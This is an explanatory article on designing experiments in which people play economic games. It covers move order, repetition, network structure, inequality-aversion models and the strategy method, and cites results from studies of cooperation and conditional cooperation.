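# Designing human game experiments: move order, repetition and network structure

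## The games and the three design choices

A game experiment is a study in which people make choices that determine how much money they and other participants earn. Economists, psychologists and network scientists use such experiments to learn when people cooperate (bear a cost so that others gain) and when they coordinate (settle on compatible choices). The word "game" comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Economists were slow to adopt the method. List (2026) recalls in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* that as late as 1985 a leading textbook said economists could not run controlled experiments as chemists do. In 2002 the economist Vernon Smith won a Nobel Prize for establishing laboratory experiments as a tool of economic research.

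The games are usually simple, often a single choice between two options. The harder part is deciding how the players interact. Two people can play the same game at the same time or in turn, once or fifty times, as a pair or within a larger group. Researchers can draw different conclusions about why the players acted as they did from each arrangement.

### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The version below comes from *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011). Payoffs are in points, each worth $0.006 in cash. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

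| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **You defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 50 points instead of 40 against a cooperator and 25 instead of 12 against a defector. But if both defect, they get 25 each, when they could have had 40 each by cooperating. The pair's combined earnings are 80 points if both cooperate, 62 if only one does and 50 if neither does.

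The linear public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the example in UEN Pressbooks' *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, four players receive $10 each and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whoever contributed. A player's earnings are therefore

earnings = 10 − own contribution + 0.5 × total contributions.

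Each dollar a player contributes returns $2 to the group, including 50 cents to that player. Economists call the 50 cents the marginal per capita return. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with $20, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps the original $10. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with $15 and the fourth with $25. Contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off whenever the multiplier (here 2) is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. The game also measures how much each player cooperates, since a player can give $3 or $7, whereas the prisoner's dilemma allows only yes or no.

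In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare, which either can catch alone. In the textbook's version, two stag hunters earn $3 each and two hare hunters earn $1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns $2 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Here nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, since $3 is more than $2, but a hunter who tries to cooperate alone earns nothing. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability p expects 3p dollars from stag and 1 + p from hare, so stag has the higher expected payoff only if p is above one half. Not knowing what the other player will do is called strategic uncertainty, and it can prevent cooperation even between two people who both want it.

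### What game theory predicts

A player's best response is the choice that earns the most given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to both of the other player's options, which makes it a dominant strategy. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy in the public goods game because a contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to the player who gives it, whatever the others do. The stag hunt has no dominant strategy, since the best response to stag is stag and the best response to hare is hare.

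A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could earn more by changing their choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two, both hunting stag and both hunting hare (leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random), so theorists need another rule to predict which one people will reach. One candidate is risk dominance. In a symmetric two-choice game like this, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its choice earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. With the payoffs above, stag and hare tie on this measure. If a lone hare hunter earned $2.50 instead of $2, hare would be risk dominant, even though both players would still prefer to hunt stag together.

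Backward induction applies when choices come in a known order. It works out the best choice at the last decision and then reasons back to the start. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma moves first and the other sees the move. The second player earns more by defecting after either move, so the first player can expect 25 from defecting and 12 from cooperating, and defects. The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma that lasts exactly ten rounds. No round follows the tenth, so both players defect in it. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't win cooperation in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first.

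This does not make constant defection a dominant strategy in the ten-round game. Against a partner who cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move, defecting in every round earns 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 40 + 50 = 410. The prediction of defection in every round depends on both players reasoning back from the last round to the first and expecting each other to do so.

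A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose the hunters move in turn and the second announces that he will hunt hare no matter what. If the first hunter believes him, hare is her best response, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if she hunted stag anyway, he would earn $3 by joining her and $2 by hunting hare, so he would join her. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both hunt stag.

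All these predictions assume that players want only to make as much money as possible for themselves and that they understand how to do it. When people cooperate where the prediction is defection, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failed prediction alone doesn't show which.

### Payment, treatments and identification

Researchers pay players according to their results because nobody can observe how much a person values a point in a game. If people prefer more money to less, a researcher who pays 50 for one outcome and 40 for another knows which one a self-interested player would prefer. Smith set out this idea, called induced value, in *Experimental economics* (1976). In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), Smith listed the ways it can fail. Some players would rather avoid the effort of thinking, and people may care about what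 others earn. Market experiments usually dealt with the second problem by telling each participant only their own rewards. That would defeat the purpose of most cooperation experiments, because a player cannot choose to help another without knowing what the other stands to gain. Payment therefore sets what each choice earns but does not determine the player's reasons for making it.

Researchers still disagree about how much the money matters. In *Experimental methods* (2026), the behavioural economist Uri Gneezy reviews work on the dictator and ultimatum games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the division, which leaves both with nothing. Gneezy concludes that real stakes make people slightly less generous than hypothetical ones, at least at the amounts laboratories usually pay, and that induced value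 is of limited use for studying moral and social motives. Real payment to real partners still has an advantage, because a player who suspects that the other person does not exist has no reason to weigh that person's earnings. This is one reason experimental economists hold to a strict norm against lying to participants.

A treatment is one complete version of the conditions that participants face. Dal Bó and Fréchette, for example, varied the payoff from mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48 points) and the known chance of another round (one half or three quarters), which makes six treatments. The matrix above applies to two of them. Comparing behaviour across treatments provides evidence about its causes. Louis Pasteur's anthrax trial of 1881, an example used in *The Arrival of Field Experiments in Economics* (Conversable Economist blog, 2024), had the same structure. Pasteur vaccinated half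 a flock, exposed all the sheep to anthrax and compared the two halves.

List points out that people, unlike sheep, choose whether to take part in a trial. If players could also pick their own treatment, the trusting ones might pick the one that rewards trust. Random assignment leaves the choice of treatment to chance, so on average the groups differ only in the conditions the researcher set. List regards this as the laboratory's particular strength, because the researcher there enforces the conditions for drawing causal conclusions instead of hoping they occur naturally. Random assignment does not change who volunteers, so it does not make a sample of students more representative of other people.

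Even a clean difference between treatments can have several explanations, and a design identifies one of them when it separates it from the others. The economist Muriel Niederle, in *Experiments* (2025), gives an example where a single game cannot do this. In an ultimatum game over $10, one player offers $5 and the other accepts. The proposer may have made this offer out of concern for the poorer player's earnings, or may care only about money and expect the other player to angrily refuse anything less.

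Niederle calls her answer design by elimination. The researcher builds a second game in which the suspected motive cannot operate and keeps everything else as similar as possible, because new instructions or a new screen layout can also change behaviour. For example, taking away the responder's power to refuse eliminates the fear of refusal. If offers then fall sharply, that fear motivated much of the generosity, and any that remains needs another explanation. Finding no difference does not prove that the motive is weak in general. If the instructions are so confusing that people press buttons at random, removing a motive will change nothing, even if that motive is strong elsewhere.

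### What one cooperative choice leaves open

A player who cooperates in the matrix above may do so because she cares about the other player and gives up only a modest number of points to help. If the other player cooperates, she earns 10 points less than she would by defecting, and the other player earns 28 more. If the other player defects, she earns 13 less and the other player earns 25 more.

She may also have cooperated because she expected the other to. That belief is not enough, since defecting against a cooperator pays best, but many people might be willing to cooperate only if the other player does too. This pattern is called conditional cooperation, and it makes both cooperation and defection hard to interpret. A defector may be selfish, or may be a conditional cooperator who expected the other player to defect. How confident a player must be that the other will cooperate depends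 on how much she dislikes exploiting a cooperator. The economists Castillo, Cross and Freer cite the econometrician Charles Manski for the general result that one cannot identify people's decision rules in games separately from their beliefs. Researchers often get around this by assuming that players' expectations are correct. As *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out, when the aim is to learn the mix of player types, this assumes that the players already know it.

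A third possibility is hope of future reward. A player with no concern for anyone else may cooperate now so that a partner will cooperate later, giving up 10 points in this round to avoid a run of rounds at 25 points each. A researcher can rule this out by making sure the players never meet again, provided they believe it.

Finally, she may be confused about which choice earns her the most. This is a particular problem in the public goods game, where the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. A selfish player can only err by contributing something, so her mistakes look like generosity.

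These explanations can all be true at once, and there are others, such as a player wanting to look good to the experimenter. But these are the ones a researcher can most easily separate by changing how the players meet.

### Three questions for any design

Move order determines what a player knows when choosing. With simultaneous moves, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one decides on Monday and the other on Tuesday. With sequential moves, a later player learns an earlier player's choice before deciding, so beliefs about that choice cannot explain what she does. The earlier player still has to guess what the later player will do, but has a new reason to cooperate, because cooperating may lead the later player to cooperate in return.

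A game can be one-shot or repeated. In a one-shot game the players do not meet again, so no later round can reward or punish a choice. In a repeated game, the same players play a series of rounds. Each round is called the stage game, and the whole series is the supergame. The series may have a known last round, or a random draw may end it, in which case the experimenter also chooses the probability of another round, called the continuation probability (δ). For the matrix above, Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even between selfish players once δ reaches 0.40. Repetition also gives people practice, which should reduce confusion. But if the partner stays the same, it also introduces hope of future reward, so a change in behaviour over the rounds could come from either reduced confusion or that hope.

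Network structure determines whose payoffs a player's choice affects. In a pair, each player affects the other. In the four-person public goods game, every member affects the payoff of every other, which is called all-to-all interaction. On a network, a player affects only certain neighbours, and the number of neighbours is the player's degree, k. The structure also affects how players can respond to one another. A player who has met a defector in a pair can defect in return without hurting anyone else. A public goods player who stops contributing to punish one free rider takes 50 cents per dollar withheld from each of the other three, including those who gave everything. Neighbours stay the same throughout on a fixed network, but on a dynamic network players can make or cut links, so a player can drop a defector and go on cooperating with everyone else.

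The three design choices can be combined freely. A researcher might have neighbours on a ring play twenty rounds, each moving after seeing what the previous player did, or have two strangers play once and choose at the same time.

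## One-shot games with simultaneous or sequential moves

In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, a player's choice reflects both her preferences and her beliefs about the other player.

### How beliefs and preferences combine

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who care about money but also dislike inequality. A player who earns x while her partner earns y has the utility

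U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α is how much she minds each point she is behind, and β is how much she minds each point she is ahead. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

Take the standard prisoner's dilemma matrix, with its payoffs of 40, 25, 50 and 12. For a player with α = β = 0.5, the utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 40 | 12 − 0.5 × 38 = −7 |
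| **You defect** | 50 − 0.5 × 38 = 31 | 25 |

If a player believes the other will cooperate with probability p, her expected payoff is 40p − 7(1 − p) = 47p − 7 from cooperating and 31p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 6p from defecting. She does at least as well by cooperating only if p ≥ 32/41, or about 0.78.

Suppose two people have these same preferences, but the first thinks the other player is 85% likely to cooperate and the second thinks 70%. The first cooperates and the second defects, and a researcher who sees only their choices might well conclude that the first is more generous.

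People with different preferences can also make the same choice. A player with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 needs to be about 96% sure that the other player will cooperate before she does, so she will nearly always defect, as a selfish player does. A cooperative choice is somewhat more informative. Under this model, nobody with β below 10/38 (about 0.26) cooperates, however confident they are, because they prefer exploiting a cooperator to cooperating with one.

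The utilities in the table also make the game a stag hunt, so two such players could both defect even though they both prefer mutual cooperation.

Researchers can ask players what they expect others to do, rather than assume, as many do, that players' expectations are correct. In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schneider and Shields (2022) had 150 students at a Californian university play six one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They then asked the students to guess how many of their possible partners had cooperated, and paid $5 for a correct answer. The average guess was 55%, but only 33% of choices were cooperative.

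Asking players what they expect can change how they play. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heuer and Orland, 2019) cites Rachel Croson's finding that people asked to predict the other player's move cooperated about 30% less than people who were not asked. In the paper's own experiment, 48 students stated how many of ten partners they expected to cooperate, then made one choice that applied to all ten. Three quarters cooperated, and the correlation between expectation and choice was 0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another 49 students could choose how many of the ten to cooperate with, and for them the correlation was 0.40. One would expect a weak correlation for all-or-nothing choices if people differ in how many partners they must expect to cooperate before cooperating themselves, since a change in belief matters only when it crosses that threshold.

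### What the second mover's reply shows

If the same two players move in turn, the second mover sees the first move, so for her p is either 0 or 1. With α = β = 0.5, she answers cooperation with cooperation (40 against 31) and defection with defection (25 against −7). If she answers cooperation with defection, then under the model her β is below 0.26, and pessimism about the other player's move cannot explain her choice.

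The reply still does not show why she prefers one outcome to the other. A second mover who returns cooperation chooses 40 points each over 50 for herself and 12 for the other player. She may dislike being ahead, or want the pair to earn 80 points instead of 62. She may also want to repay a kindness, which players cannot do when neither knows what the other has done.

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for reciprocation. Their participants, in Britain and the United States, each played ten times, with a new partner every time. The first mover's choice influenced the second mover's cooperation more than any other factor they examined, including payoffs, country and gender. Clark and Sefton interpreted this as reciprocation rather than unconditional altruism.

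In the standard matrix, a second mover who cooperates only after cooperation is not necessarily a reciprocator, because giving up 10 points gives a cooperator 28, while giving up 13 gives a defector only 25. Someone who always values the other's points at 40% of her own would help the cooperator but not the defector. Other payoffs can rule out this explanation. In one of Schneider and Shields's games, the second mover could give up $3 to give a cooperator $3, or give up $1 to give a defector $5. An altruist would be more willing to help the defector, yet 39% of second movers cooperated after cooperation and 5% after defection.

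Clark and Sefton also found that people cooperated less as they played more games, and reciprocated less when doing so was more expensive. The second result comes partly from a treatment that doubled the payoff from exploiting a cooperator. In that treatment, mutual cooperation also no longer gave the pair its highest combined earnings, which is another possible reason for people to cooperate less.

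With direct response, the second mover sees the first mover's actual move and replies only to that, so the researcher gets one reply from each second mover. If 40 of 100 first movers cooperate, there will be 40 replies to cooperation and 60 to defection. The researcher cannot tell whether someone who cooperated after cooperation would also have cooperated after defection. In games that discourage first movers from cooperating, there will also be few replies to cooperation, which are usually the ones the researcher wants. One way to avoid both problems is to ask each second mover to reply to every possible move.

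In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) asked participants recruited online to plan, as second mover, a response to each possible first move. Of 138 people who started, 106 finished. Each played eight different sequential dilemmas in both roles and saw no results until the end. On average, 38% of the second-mover plans were conditionally cooperative, 45% were to defect whatever happened, 12% were to cooperate whatever happened, and 5% were to do the opposite of the first mover. If the same people had instead responded only to the first mover's actual choice (direct response), they would have cooperated 50% of the time after cooperation and 17% after defection. Those two figures alone are compatible with any share of conditional cooperators from 33% to 50%.

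Mutual cooperation paid 500 tokens ($5) in all eight games. A player who exploited a cooperator earned 600 or 800 tokens, and the exploited player earned between 20 and 180. Only 26% of participants kept the same second-mover plan throughout, half of them always defecting and half always cooperating conditionally. Conditional cooperation fell by 9 percentage points on average when the gain from exploitation was larger, and rose by 6 points when exploitation did more damage to the first mover. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), the longer account of this work, also reports that most second movers changed their plans from game to game.

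People with stable preferences could switch in this way. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second mover returns cooperation if β is greater than the gain from exploitation divided by the gap in earnings it would create. This threshold ranges from 0.17 to 0.48 across the eight games, so a person with β = 0.3 should cooperate conditionally in the four games with the small gain and defect in the other four. The model fits the data only loosely. One game with a threshold of 0.20 produced 36% conditional cooperation, while another with a threshold of 0.38 produced 39%. Whether or not the model explains the switching, a person who cooperates conditionally in one matrix can't be assumed to do so in another.

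### What the first mover's choice leaves open

The first mover still has to guess, but now about whether the second mover will return cooperation. Suppose a fraction q of second movers do, and everyone answers defection with defection. In the standard matrix, a selfish first mover expects 40q + 12(1 − q) from cooperating and 25 from defecting, so she should cooperate if q is at least 13/28, or about 0.46. A player with α = β = 0.5 needs q to be at least 32/47, or about 0.68, because she also minds ending up behind. Here, a dislike of inequality makes first movers more cautious than pure self-interest does. Someone who values each of the other player's points at slightly more than half of one of her own will cooperate even if she is sure of being exploited. A cooperative first move can therefore come from calculation, trust or generosity.

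Schneider and Shields put every student in every position, using the same six matrices. Averaged over all six, cooperation was as follows:

| Position | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 33% |
| First mover | 40% |
| Second mover, after cooperation | 42% |
| Second mover, after defection | 4% |

The students always made their simultaneous choices first, so task order could have affected the comparison. But if cooperation generally declines with practice, as Clark and Sefton found, moving in turn may increase cooperation by more than the table shows.

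In the matrix with the highest reward for mutual cooperation ($6 each), 57% of second movers cooperated when the first mover had. A first mover could expect to earn about $3.87 by cooperating and $2.20 by defecting. Cooperating was therefore in first movers' own financial interest, but only 52% did so. The other 48% may have underestimated how often second movers would cooperate, or disliked the prospect of being exploited.

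Schneider and Shields mainly wanted to identify the motive for cooperation. They compared a game that paid each player $4 if both cooperated with one that paid $4 to one player and $6 to the other. For the player who gets $4 either way, a wish to raise total earnings favours more cooperation in the unequal game, and an aversion to inequality favours less. With simultaneous moves, these players cooperated 37% of the time in the equal game and 24% in the unequal one. Players who got $6 for mutual cooperation cooperated 51% of the time when their partner also got $6, and 36% when the partner got $4. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality was the main influence, at least when players move simultaneously.

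Inequality hardly affected their second movers, however. After the first mover cooperated, second movers' cooperation rates were 37% and 35% in the first comparison and 57% in both games of the second. If students simply disliked unequal outcomes, that dislike should also have affected second movers, who already knew the other player's move. Inequality more likely made players less confident that the other would cooperate. Their stated expectations of cooperation did fall, by 3 percentage points in the first comparison and 8 in the second.

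### Choosing without knowing

Schneider and Shields's students cooperated more when they knew that the other player had cooperated than when they did not know the other's move. Shafir and Tversky (1992) reported the opposite in *Thinking through uncertainty*. Each person played the same dilemma under three conditions. Players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know.

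Many individuals defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when the move was hidden. No belief about the hidden move can justify this, because if defection is better against either move, it is better whatever probability the player assigns to each move. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would make the same choice whichever way an event turns out should also make it before learning the result.

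A low rate of defection among players who don't know the other player's move may be consistent with the sure-thing principle, because different people may defect depending on which move they know the other player made. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2024) derives the limits that the principle does impose on group percentages. If 97% defect when they know the other player made one move and 84% when they know the other player made the other, at least 81% must be willing to defect in both cases, and all of them should also defect when they don't know. Shafir and Tversky observed 63%, well below this minimum.

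Later results are mixed. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) lists two replications, by Croson and by Li and Taplin, and adds a third with 88 students. The last column of the table below applies Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's limit to each study.

| Study | Defected after defection | Defected after cooperation | Defected, move unknown | Lowest rate the principle allows |
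|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
| Croson | 67% | 32% | 30% | 0% |
| Li and Taplin | 83% | 66% | 60% | 49% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% |

The percentages alone show a violation only in the first and last rows. The studies also differed in who participants played. Shafir and Tversky's participants and Li and Taplin's thought they were playing people but played a computer. Croson used real pairs. Busemeyer and colleagues truthfully told their students that the opponent was a computer, and 34% still cooperated when its move was hidden. Generosity can hardly explain that, since no other person benefited.

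Shafir and Tversky suggested that people half-consciously act as though their own cooperation could make the other player cooperate, an idea that makes no sense once they know the other's move. Another possibility is that a hidden move confuses people and they guess more often, which would pull defection towards 50%. Practice could also have contributed in Busemeyer and colleagues' experiment, where each matrix always appeared first with the move hidden.

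### When moving first discourages contributions

Moving first can encourage cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in some public goods games it gives a player a reason to contribute less. If the first mover contributes nothing and the second still wants the good, the second has to pay for it. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues tested this with 192 students at Nottingham (*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, 2009).

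Each player in a pair received 17 tokens. A token kept earned its owner 50 points, and a token put in the shared account earned points for both players, but fewer as the account grew. One player (HIGH) valued the account more than the other (LOW). A selfish HIGH would add tokens until the account held 15, and a selfish LOW only until it held 6. With simultaneous moves, the equilibrium is for HIGH to contribute all 15 tokens. If HIGH moves first, she can contribute nothing and leave LOW to contribute 6. The students played for 15 rounds and were randomly re-paired within groups of eight.

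Contributions averaged 14.3 tokens with simultaneous moves, 13.3 when LOW moved first and 10.2 when HIGH did. The differences were in the predicted direction, but HIGH earned only 1,203 points on average when moving first, against 1,289 with simultaneous moves and a predicted 1,340. Very few first movers managed to leave the whole cost to their partner. When LOW moved first, HIGH cut her contribution below what her own interest required in 49% of games. Across these treatments, 65% of such cuts came after the first mover had contributed two tokens or fewer. Because a second mover faces no strategic uncertainty, Gächter and colleagues could interpret the cuts as punishment. It was harder for them to tell whether first movers who contributed were being fair or avoiding punishment.

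In another set of games, LOW valued the account so little that HIGH should supply all 15 tokens whoever moved first. Move order should have made no difference, but each player earned most when moving second. HIGH averaged 1,321 points when moving second and 1,164 when moving first, and LOW averaged 1,373 and 1,219. Second movers were more willing to punish than to reward. When HIGH moved first, only a voluntary reward from LOW could have evened out the earnings, and LOW rarely gave one.

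### Timing without observation

In a sequential game, unlike a simultaneous one, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. In standard game theory, the order of moves matters only if the later player sees the earlier move. If she does not see it, the game has the same payoff matrix and Nash equilibria as the simultaneous version, but people do not always play the two versions the same way.

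In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make matching choices but disagree about which match is better. Suppose each gets 600 points if they match on her own favourite, 200 if they match on the other's and nothing if they fail to match. If both randomise as the symmetric equilibrium requires, each picks her own favourite three quarters of the time, and they match in only three games out of eight. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross told players that one of them would choose first, although the other would not see the choice. Pairs then settled more often on the first mover's favourite, because the announced order gave both players a shared hint about which equilibrium to expect.

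Amnon Rapoport's *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (1997) found order effects in three other settings: public goods provision, resource dilemmas (in which players draw from a common pool) and pure coordination games.

Two explanations fit the effect of unobserved move order in the battle of the sexes equally well. Players may use the order to break the tie between equilibria, in favour of whoever goes first. Or the later player may reason as if he could see the earlier move, and the earlier player may count on that, which theorists call virtual observability. Roberto Weber, Colin Camerer and Marc Knez tried to separate the two explanations in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games* (2004). In a weak-link game, everybody's payoff depends on the lowest choice in the group, and all players agree on which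 equilibrium is best, so going first cannot favour one person's preferred outcome. Unobserved timing still had a small effect on behaviour in this game and in ultimatum bargaining. Large effects seem to need a conflict over equilibria that the order can settle.

Researchers can also hide players' positions in the order from them. Gallice and Monzón showed theoretically that selfish players who move in sequence can sustain full cooperation if they see only some of the earlier moves and do not know their own position. A player who sees only cooperation may be early in the sequence, where defecting would lead later players to defect too. If she knew she was last, she would not have this reason to cooperate. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) describes an experiment designed to test this prediction in a prisoner's dilemma with several players.

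Two designs with the same payoff matrix are therefore equivalent only under assumptions about the players. For selfish players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an unobserved order should not matter, because defection gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. For players with α = β = 0.5, the same dilemma is a stag hunt, and announcing the order could change which equilibrium they expect. If one person chooses on Monday and another on Tuesday, the researcher should decide whether to tell them, and do the same in every treatment.

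To find out why simultaneous and sequential play differ, a researcher needs a third version in which players know the order of moves but the second player cannot see the first player's move. The difference in behavior between this version and the simultaneous game measures the effect of timing, and the difference between it and the fully sequential game measures the effect of seeing the move.

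## The strategy method and the problem of confusion

Gächter, Lee and Sefton used the strategy method, in which participants plan a reply to each possible first move and the experimenter carries out the one that applies. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game in which the first mover could either end play at once or pass the decision to a second player. Only five of 66 first movers passed, so direct response, which collects replies only to moves actually made, would have produced five replies instead of the 66 that the strategy method produced.

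The other 61 replies are useful only if they match what people would actually do. Even then, researchers can infer a person's motive from a reply only if that person understands the payoffs it leads to. Researchers have disputed whether either condition holds.

### Selten's procedure and the contribution table

The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967. In an older procedure, participants played a game normally and wrote down a reason for every choice, and researchers sorted the reasons into categories. Selten instead had people play several times with direct response until they knew the game well. Participants then each wrote out a complete strategy, covering every situation where they might have to decide. They could discuss it with the experimenters and revise it as the experiment went on. Selten's games were complicated, and Chen and Schonger (2023),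 in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, note that he also used group discussions to help people form their strategies. Researchers today usually leave out the practice, the discussion and the advice. They use much simpler games, typically with two players who move once each, and just ask for the strategy.

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr adapted the method to the public goods game, and researchers now routinely use their version to measure conditional cooperation in groups. In the usual set-up, four players receive 20 tokens each and the marginal per capita return is 0.4, so a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens and the other three gain 1.2 in total.

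Each player first chooses an unconditional contribution from 0 to 20 tokens. She then fills in a 21-row table, stating how much she would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A random draw then picks one member of the group. The experimenter uses that member's table and the other three members' unconditional contributions to determine what each player actually contributes.

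Suppose the draw picks Anna, and the others gave 4, 10 and 13 tokens. Their average is 9, and Anna wrote 6 in that row. The pot then holds 33 tokens and she earns 20 − 6 + 0.4 × 33 = 27.2. If she had written 0, she would have earned 30.8 and each of the others 2.4 less. Since any row might count, Anna has a financial incentive to take every row seriously, though the incentive for any single row is weak because most rows never count.

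As with a second mover in a pair, pessimism about the others cannot explain a low entry in Anna's table. A player who understands the game and wants only to earn as much as possible should write 0 in all 21 rows.

Researchers sort players into types by the shape of their tables. A free rider writes 0 in every row. A conditional cooperator contributes more as the others contribute more. Researchers label most of the remaining players "other". A review by Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk put the average share of conditional cooperators at 62%.

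Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion predicts only a narrow form of conditional giving. With several partners, the model averages the gaps between a player and each of the others. If the other three all gave 9 tokens, each token by which Anna falls short of 9 saves her 0.6 tokens and puts her one token further ahead of everybody. She should therefore give exactly 9 if her β is above 0.6, and nothing if it is below. The model does not explain a table in which her contribution rises by half a token for every token the others give.

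### When a plan should match a real choice

In standard game theory, it makes no difference whether a player decides when they reach a move or writes the decision down beforehand. Any pair of strategies leads to the same payments under either method, so a player who cares only about the final outcome has no reason to plan one thing and do another.

Chen and Schonger accept this argument for money but not for everything players value. A player may care about what she said she would do at a move, even if play never reaches that move. In their example, a proposer divides 50 and can offer the responder either 10 or 25. The responder gets satisfaction worth b, between 0 and 10, from not being someone who accepts the low offer.

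With direct response, she sees an offer of 10 and compares 10 for accepting with b for refusing. She accepts. With the strategy method, she must choose a plan before she knows the offer. If she thinks the low offer has probability p, her two sensible plans are worth

accept either offer: 10p + 25(1 − p) = 25 − 15p

accept only 25: bp + (25 + b)(1 − p) = 25 + b − 25p.

Declaring the tougher plan gives her the satisfaction for certain, and she loses the 10 only if the low offer comes, so that plan is better whenever p is below b/10. If b is 3, she will refuse the low offer in advance as long as she thinks it less than 30% likely. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers 10 under direct response and 25 under the strategy method.

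The example assumes that the declaration alone gives her all of b. If she instead lost the satisfaction only by actually taking a low offer, the plan to accept either offer would be worth 10p + (25 + b)(1 − p). This is more than the tougher plan is worth for any p above zero, so the two methods would agree. Chen and Schonger's general condition is that a plan must have the same value to the player as the outcome it leads to, apart from a change of scale. An experimenter cannot tell from the payments whether this condition holds.

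Plans and real choices can also differ among people who care only about money, if they doubt that others reason perfectly. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, using a game in which two players take turns to "take" or "pass". Taking ends the game and gives the taker the larger share. Passing increases what the players can earn later, but a player who passes earns less than by taking if the other player takes on the next turn. Backward induction therefore predicts that the first player takes at once, but people usually don't.

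The games had six stages, so each player had up to three chances to take. Hu and colleagues collected choices in three ways. Under direct response, players decided when their turn came. Under the full strategy method, they marked "take" or "pass" in advance for each of their three turns, including turns that their own earlier choices made unreachable. Under the reduced strategy method, they picked one of four plans: take at the first chance, the second or the third, or never. A rational player should reach the same result in all three versions, but someone who chooses at random will not:

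| | First chance | Second chance | Third chance | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Full strategy method | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Reduced strategy method | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A player who chooses at random takes later on average under the reduced method because she picks once from four plans instead of choosing between two actions at every turn. Hu and colleagues used a model in which some people choose at random and everyone else assumes that others reason less deeply than they do themselves. Players who reason more deeply then gain by passing for longer too, so games should last longer under the reduced method than under the other two, where they should last equally long.

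Each of 192 participants at two Californian universities played six such games under all three methods. Games ended on average at stage 3.86 under direct response, 3.86 under the full method and 4.00 under the reduced one. The difference is small but statistically significant, and its direction fits the model, though its size across games does not. Hu and colleagues had chosen three games in which the model predicted a large gap between the reduced method and direct response, and three in which it predicted a small one, but the gap averaged 0.12 of a stage in the first set and 0.17 in the second. The model did better once they allowed players to make errors, with costly errors less common. Direct response always came last, so practice could have affected comparisons with it, but practice can't explain the gap between the two strategy methods, whose order varied.

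The contribution table does not have this problem, because each row gives Anna the same 21 options she would have if she saw the average first. The number of options does change when an experimenter asks for a cutoff, such as the smallest offer a responder would accept. Brandts and Charness cite a $10 ultimatum game by Sally Blount and Max Bazerman. The median smallest acceptable offer was $5.00 among responders who named the amount themselves and $2.50 among those who considered specific offers one by one.

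### Comparisons with direct response

Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct response. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. The sixteen include two experiments relevant to cooperation. In Brandts and Charness's earlier experiment with a prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, no choice by either mover differed significantly between the methods. Fischbacher and Gächter had people fill in the contribution table and also make ordinary contributions in ten rounds. Most people contributed within two tokens of what their tables implied in at least seven of the ten rounds.

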